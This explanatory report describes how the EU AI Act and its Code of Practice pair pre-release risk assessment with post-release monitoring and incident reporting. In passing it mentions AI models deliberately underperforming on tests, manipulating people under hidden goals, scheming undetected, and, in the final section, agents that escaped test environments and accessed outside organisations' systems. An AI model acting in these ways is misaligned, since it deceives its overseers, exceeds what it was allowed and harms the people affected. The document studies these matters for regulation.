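# How the EU AI Act combines risk assessment before release with monitoring after it

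## What does the AI Act require before and after release, and of whom?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added the chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating over the Commission's proposal.

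The AI Act has two sets of rules that combine an assessment before release with monitoring after it, but they bind different organisations. One set covers AI models, which may each end up in thousands of products. The other covers "high-risk" systems, which are products with a stated use, such as sorting job applications.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended law, contains most of the Article 3 terms used here. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. OpenAI's GPT models are examples, and ChatGPT is an AI system built on them. OpenAI is the provider of both because it develops them and places them on the market under its own name. A law firm whose staff use ChatGPT at work is a deployer. "Release" here means "placing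 on the market", the legal term for first making a model or system available in the EU. A company that releases a model in the EU has the same duties whether it is American, Chinese or French.

Articles 51 to 55 set out the duties of providers of the most capable models. For high-risk systems, Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before first use, and Articles 72 and 73 require the provider to monitor the system afterwards and report serious incidents. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act (such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding on welfare benefits), or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety laws already cover.

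### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The stricter duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. A fault in one company's chatbot, even a serious one, would not normally qualify.

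A model can enter the category in two ways, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the amended Act. Either it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act that the category is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. As the most advanced models improve, a model that belongs in the category today might not belong in three years.

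Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on how providers should count these operations. For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total as six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on.

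Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 10% below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model to reason better, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption applies, because the threshold applies to cumulative training compute.

The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, as an indicative criterion for models that generate language, images or video. Providers of models between the two figures must meet the documentation and transparency duties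 but not the systemic-risk duties. By the Commission's estimate, a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions, and only a handful of companies do one.

A compute threshold can cover a mediocre model whose training wasted compute and miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The Act provides a way to correct each error, and the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

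The provider must first notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers choose a model's size and training data in advance, so the two weeks can be over well before training starts. This is probably the earliest deadline in the scheme.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, adds that the guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities.

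The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users. It can also designate a model that the provider should have reported but did not. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It must also adjust the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

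These rules rely heavily on what companies tell the Commission about themselves. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders that criticises this reliance. The Future Society and two other non-profit organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their claims about compute. The criticism is fair, because an outsider cannot determine a model's training compute from the finished product, and a provider just over the threshold has an obvious motive to underreport it.

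### The four duties on providers of these models

Article 55(1) lists what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do, on top of the documentation duties that apply to general-purpose models in general. In the order of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from a website on which that non-profit organisation reproduces the Act, the provider must:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider has to document the results.
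2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they come from developing the model, from releasing it or from people using it.
3. Track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
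4. Keep the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, adequately secure against cyberattack.

None of the four duties includes the phrase "before release". The second explicitly covers risks from use, which continues for as long as the model is available. A provider that assessed its model thoroughly on launch day and never again would therefore struggle to show that it had complied, even though evaluation and risk assessment look like things to do first and incident reporting like something for later.

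The Act specifies little more about timing or method. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers may voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of compliance.

The third duty concerns serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Model providers have to report these too, although many of the systems belong to other companies that have built on the model.

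### Article 27: an assessment of a known use

The deployer, meaning the organisation about to use a high-risk system on members of the public, must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment.

Only some deployers have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these public services. Article 27 also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens job applicants with a high-risk hiring tool must therefore assess the effect on their rights, but a supermarket chain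 using the same tool need not. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumers' federation, criticises this limited scope and the thin procedural safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, which shows the amended wording next to the old, lists six things that the assessment must contain. An invented bank, which has bought a scoring system to help decide on consumer loans, might fill them in like this:

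- *The process in which the deployer will use the system.* The system scores every online application under €20,000, and a loan officer decides the borderline cases.
- *For how long, and how often.* Several hundred times a day, for the three years of the contract.
- *The categories of people likely to be affected.* Loan applicants, among them recent immigrants and young adults with short credit histories.
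- *The specific risks of harm to those people, in light of the information that the system's provider supplies.* The system may reject applicants with short histories more often than their actual repayment record would justify.
- *How human oversight works.* Which officers can overrule a score, and on what grounds.
- *What happens if the risks materialise.* Who inside the bank can suspend the system, and where a rejected applicant can complain.

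The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, the bank may reuse an earlier assessment, either its own or the provider's. If the bank later considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information, but there is no fixed date for a review. It must also notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not oblige the bank to publish the assessment or to consult loan applicants while writing it.

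Each of those entries depends on knowing how the system will be used. The provider of a general chatbot could complete almost none of them, since it does not know who will use the chatbot, in what process, how often or on whom. Article 27 does not require it to, because the article applies only to deployers and only to high-risk uses, which do not include general conversation. If a welfare office starts to decide benefit claims with the chatbot, the office must do the assessment. The office may also become the legal provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed what the system is for. In that case the original provider will have to supply documentation, known limitations and technical access once this part of the Act starts to apply to Annex III uses in December 2027. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into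 a high-risk system, as a careful company presumably will.

For the model underneath the chatbot, the Act relies on Article 55 instead. This article requires the provider to judge risks from uses it has not seen and often did not intend, which is much harder than filling in the bank's six entries.

### The dates, and what changed in July 2026

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. According to Recital 40 of the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules were both late. The Omnibus also made other changes, including banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and putting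 the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's note, stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Guidance from before July 2026, including CECU's, still gives the old date for Article 27.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, for models released from that day |
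| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* has the amended timetable. A separate transitional rule gives older models the extra time. Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* describes this rule as a way to let suppliers adapt. The extra time has a limited effect because developers now replace their leading models every few months, and few people will still be using a model from early 2025 in the summer of 2027.

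Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards (new text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank puts its scoring system into service in 2026 and does not change its design, it will never owe an assessment under Article 27. Recital 39 extends the exemption to later copies of the same system, so on a literal reading even a bank that first buys one in 2029 could be exempt. A supervisor might answer that the recital is about selling systems and that a new deployment is still a first use, but the text does not settle the question.

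The Omnibus also changed how Article 27 relates the fundamental rights assessment to the data protection impact assessment. EU privacy law already requires organisations to make a data protection assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, so a bank that scores loan applicants would normally have one. The old text said that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. Under the new text, where the data protection assessment already meets one of Article 27's obligations, the deployer may cross-refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment.

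Civil society groups were mostly relieved by this, having feared worse. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), recounts that some industry actors had proposed abolishing the assessment altogether, and that at one stage the data protection assessment might in effect have replaced it. ECNL had itself recommended cross-references. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, is warier. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), it wants to watch whether the option becomes a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. The wording supports ECNL's view, since a deployer may cross-refer only for obligations that the other document already meets. A data protection assessment that never considered whether immigrants get fewer loans does not meet the obligation to assess risks of harm. It is less clear whether anyone at the market surveillance authority will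 check.

The 2024 text already required the AI Office to develop a template questionnaire for deployers to fill in, and the Omnibus added that it must leave room for the cross-references. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, but so far there is only a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and put it out for comment on 16 November 2026, together with a draft notice on which deployers have to make an assessment and when. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

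## How does the Code of Practice tell developers to assess systemic risk before release?

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice provides the details that Article 55 lacks for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the chapter over nine months for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which has ten commitments and four appendices. The first seven commitments cover the steps from writing a general safety policy to reporting on a particular model, and a company has to do nearly all of this work before release.

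### What signing is worth, and who has signed

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. However, the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The European Parliament and Council wrote in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which means that regulators don't have to assume a company complies with the law because it follows the Code. The Commission could therefore accept that a company followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55, although that case would be awkward to bring after it had called the Code adequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code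 by implementing act, a type of binding EU decision. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstate the Code's legal force by claiming that signatories get a "presumption of conformity".

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Safety and Security chapter probably applies to a minority of the 21, since its drafters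 assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

### The framework and its tiers

A signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. In it, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

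The following hypothetical example continues through the later steps, and its numbers are invented. A company is about to release a chatbot model and needs risk tiers for harmful manipulation. It bases them on an experiment in which the model argues one side of a political question with some participants, while others read printed arguments for the same side. Tier 1 begins where talking to the model leads 5 more participants per 100 to switch sides than reading does, and Tier 2 begins at 15 more per 100. A model in Tier 1 needs safeguards against mass political messaging.

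The Code does not supply these numbers. The company could have set the first threshold at 3 or at 10, as long as it justified the choice. CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance when a launch is near. That is only partly true, because a signatory may update its framework at any time. It must record and explain the change and show it to the AI Office within five business days, so the regulator would learn of a threshold changed just before a launch.

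### Which risks count

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.* The model could make an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence.* The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
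- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The company then has to look for others by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. For each risk, the company considers where it might come from, such as a bias in the model or a large number of users. It also considers whether the risk meets the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The Code lists six further features that point towards a systemic risk, including speed and irreversibility, but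 does not specify how many are enough.

The condition about high-impact capabilities probably excludes the most risks. Suppose a model writes weaker job references for women than for men. With hundreds of millions of users, the effect on the market could be large and widespread. But older and weaker models have similar biases, so the company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and leave it out. A critic might reply that only a very capable model would be used to write so many references. The company must describe its selection process to the AI Office, which can then object. If the company leaves bias out, its assessment would include little about fundamental rights, because the four compulsory risks barely cover them outside manipulation, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out.

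For each risk it has identified, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In the example, a political consultancy uses the model to run thousands of fake accounts, which hold long private conversations with undecided voters in the month before a national election.

Testers still have to turn a scenario into something they can measure, and the Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which of the four risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks suit the Code, therefore had to use its own panel of experts to match capabilities to risks. For cyber offence, the panel chose knowledge of software vulnerabilities, combined with a tendency to use capabilities destructively and to disregard the law, though another panel might have chosen differently.

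### Evidence, with and without the model

Developers can gather some of the evidence without testing the model. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, checks of the training data and interviews with experts or members of the public. The company in the example would want to know how earlier influence campaigns worked and how many voters answer messages from strangers.

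The Code sets demanding standards for tests on the model itself. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should be able to test a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. The results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

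That last requirement is hard to meet for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read cards slanted towards one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and could act on it, including with money. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some chats and gave it only a hidden goal in others.

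The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and countries. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a provider could not simply apply the figures to voters in the EU. The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, but this count did not consistently predict success. If it had, companies could test a model's behaviour without recruiting thousands of people. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) adds that the model that manipulates most in one task may not do so in another.

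In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how regulators can decide how much testing is enough. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. One example is HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the piece of code containing a vulnerability. A model that fails even with this hint is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds needs a more realistic test, because the hint may explain its success. They conclude that weighing the value of a better test against its cost is partly a "normative judgment".

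### From a test score to a decision

In the example, the version of the chatbot without safeguards makes 6 in 100 more participants switch sides than the printed arguments do, which puts it in Tier 1. The company must now model how this could lead to harm, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Say that the consultancy contacts 2 million voters and 5% of them have a full conversation:

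2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 6,000 votes

The 6% comes from an experiment, but the 5% is a guess. If the true share is 1%, the campaign changes 1,200 votes, and if it is 20%, 24,000. The experiment also recorded what people said minutes after a conversation, while the risk depends on how they vote weeks later. The estimate also leaves out the probability that a consultancy will attempt such a campaign. The Code leaves room for these gaps, since it allows a company to express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

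The company may go ahead only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. When judging this, it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves or users get around the safeguards. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users at first. The company must also protect the model against theft.

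The company in the example trains its chatbot to refuse covert political persuasion and blocks accounts that send similar messages to thousands of people. In a second experiment, the effect falls to 2 in 100, or 3 in 100 when testers try to trick the model. The company releases the model because it had decided in advance to accept any effect below 4 in 100, which is one point under the tier. Under the earlier assumptions, the consultancy's campaign would still change about 3,000 votes if it evaded the blocks. No experiment can show whether that is acceptable. Under the Code, the company decides and must justify its decision to the AI Office.

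### Outside evaluators and similar models

Companies have reasons to be lenient when testing their own products, so the Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must know the field, protect confidential information and not depend on the company financially. One of two exceptions allows a company to proceed without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

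The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. A new model qualifies if it creates no materially different foreseeable risk scenarios, scores no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and gives the company no other reason to think it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot would often qualify. The company then needs no outside evaluator for that risk and has lighter duties to update and publish its findings.

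A model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's own assessment if it was on the market before 10 July 2025, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This saves a lot of duplicate work on weak models, but an untested assumption about an old model can carry over to a new one. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

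### What the AI Office receives

The company reports its findings in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. The report compares the risks with and without safeguards and describes how the company tested the model. It also gives all relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions.

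| Time | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release | Finish the framework |
| Before release | Complete the full assessment, add any safeguards needed and decide that the risks are acceptable |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version |
| Up to 15 business days after release | Send the full report, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith |
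| Before releasing a change to the model that undermines the original justification | Repeat the assessment and update the report |

The interim version must contain the company's justification for release but can omit the detailed test results, so the AI Office may not see those results until three weeks after the model's public release. Even when the full report arrives on time, the Code does not require the Office's approval for release. Monitoring and incident reporting then continue for as long as the model is available.

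The public is entitled to much less, because a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises how little outside scrutiny this allows.

### A published example: Gemini 3 Pro

Some signatories publish reports anyway. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) follows the company's own framework, but the steps are recognisably the Code's: identifying risks, modelling threats, testing and deciding. In place of tiers, Google uses "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds that show when a model is getting close. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the levels, and Google released it.

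The detail varies by risk. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set but none of 13 from a newer one, and it met the alert threshold. For weapons, Google combined its own tests with those of outside evaluators, who found that the model saved time for trained users but offered little to others. For manipulation, the results table gives no figure, only the finding that the model was more effective than a baseline without generative AI but not significantly more than earlier models. Akbulut and colleagues published fuller results, including the comparison between countries, four months after the report. Google calls its manipulation level exploratory. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, possibly causing severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026).

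Google's published assessment has gaps that matter under the Code. The weapons section does not name the outside evaluators. They tested an earlier version of the model, though Google found no material change in capability afterwards. Google did not try to quantify the harm that could follow from AI that automates AI research. The Code requires acceptance criteria for loss of control, but Google had no explicit criteria for its exploratory misalignment tests, which look for models that can scheme undetected. Google may have given the AI Office more information than it published.

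Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, partly fills the last gap. It adds a lower level for misalignment and a rule for when a model that reaches that level is acceptable. It also acknowledges that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

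One rule in the updated framework leaves a lot of room for such judgment. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own model would then add little danger. This is reasonable for one company alone, but every frontier developer could make the same argument by citing the others' models.

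## What must be monitored and reported after release, and is it enforced?

A developer has to guess some of the numbers in its pre-release assessment, because nobody has used the model yet. The company in the earlier example assumed that 5% of the voters contacted by a political consultancy would have a full conversation with its chatbot. Once the model is on the market, the company can check that assumption against actual use, and the Code of Practice requires it to do so.

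### Monitoring a released model

Signatories of the Code must gather information on what a released model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, and use this to check whether the risks are still acceptable. The Code lets companies choose their methods but suggests some, such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying outsiders who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A signatory that builds its own products on the model must monitor it in those products too. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions.

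How much a developer can learn about its model's use depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can analyse how people use ChatGPT, but it knows less about a product that another company builds on the same model. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't log most use, and has to rely on forums, research and tip-offs.

Suppose the company in the example discovers a real campaign in which 20% of the contacted voters had a full conversation. With the safeguarded chatbot's effect of up to 3 in 100, the estimate becomes:

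2,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 12,000 votes

That is four times the figure the company based its release on. Under the Code, a signatory must reassess the risks and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting them has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include new uses of the model, additional tools that make it more capable, evidence that the original tests were inaccurate, and serious incidents or near misses, including those involving a similar model. If the company no longer finds the risk acceptable, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

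The company judges what is "material", which gives it some room to ignore bad news. To limit this, signatories must update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due for release within a month. Many models will have a successor before their first update is due.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code does, and its deadlines largely match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for providers of high-risk systems:

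| Harm | Models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

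These are the maximum times allowed for a first report. Under the Code, the time starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that it contributed to the harm. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis and any related near misses found through monitoring. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, still have the duty in Article 55, but the Code's fixed deadlines do not apply to them.

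The cybersecurity row is unusual because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A break-in that causes no death, disruption or serious damage might fall outside the definition, though it would often breach data protection law and so count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Code removes this uncertainty for its signatories.

The consultancy's campaign is harder to classify. If the consultancy used voters' personal data unlawfully, the campaign breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the Act's definition includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly. The company would then have 15 days to report it. It could argue that the chatbot didn't help the consultancy break the law, because the data came from elsewhere. If the company had blocked the campaign before it reached any voters, this would probably have been a near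 miss. A near miss alone doesn't have to be reported, but the company may have to consider it in a new assessment.

### Monitoring high-risk systems

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Much of this data has to come from deployers. For example, a company that sells a credit-scoring system to a bank would need the bank's figures on who was rejected and who repaid. Police forces and other law enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

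The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the product's technical documentation. The 2024 text, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. In Recital 41, the European Parliament and Council describe the template as voluntary and argue that providers can now design monitoring to suit their own organisation. Without a binding template, supervisors may find it harder to compare providers' plans.

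If the bank discovers that the system unlawfully disadvantages immigrants, it must tell the provider, which has up to 15 days to report to the national market surveillance authority. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that the system caused or probably caused the breach. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Article 73 sets a two-day limit for reporting a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

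The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the reporting duty interacts with reporting under other EU laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, updated after the Omnibus, still lists the final version as unpublished.

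### Do Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet?

Sources disagree on when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applying since that day to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. The text of Article 113 supports both sources. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to them.

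However, these articles bind only providers of high-risk systems. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk, and it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no system is legally high-risk before then. Article 111(2) also exempts systems released before the start date, which includes every system on the market today.

The Commission's statements fit this reading, although none addresses the point directly. In September 2025, before the Omnibus, the Commission wrote that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. Its press release after the Omnibus, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, announces that "the rules on high-risk AI systems" have been postponed and makes no exception for monitoring or reporting. It would also be strange to schedule guidance on the monitoring plan for September 2027 if companies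 had needed a plan since August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 formally apply but almost certainly bind nobody yet. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in early 2027, its provider will have no duty under Article 73 to report the discrimination. Other laws, such as those on data protection and medical devices, have their own reporting rules.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

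The duties on models already apply, and a difficult case soon arose. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and accessed the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is placed on the market. But Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development".

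Several lawyers and commentators think the exemption settles the matter. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, concludes that the OpenAI incident probably falls outside the reporting duty too, because that duty applies to providers of models on the market. On this reading, the word "development" still has a purpose, because a released model can carry risks that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive its users, and the provider must deal with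 those.

The Commission favours a broader reading. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

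The official's test is sensible policy, but it is not in Article 2(8), which depends on when an activity takes place, not where its effects are felt. The article has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accident well. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models offer better support. They treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count later versions by the same developer as the same model. The duties on a released model might therefore extend to an internal model from the same training run.

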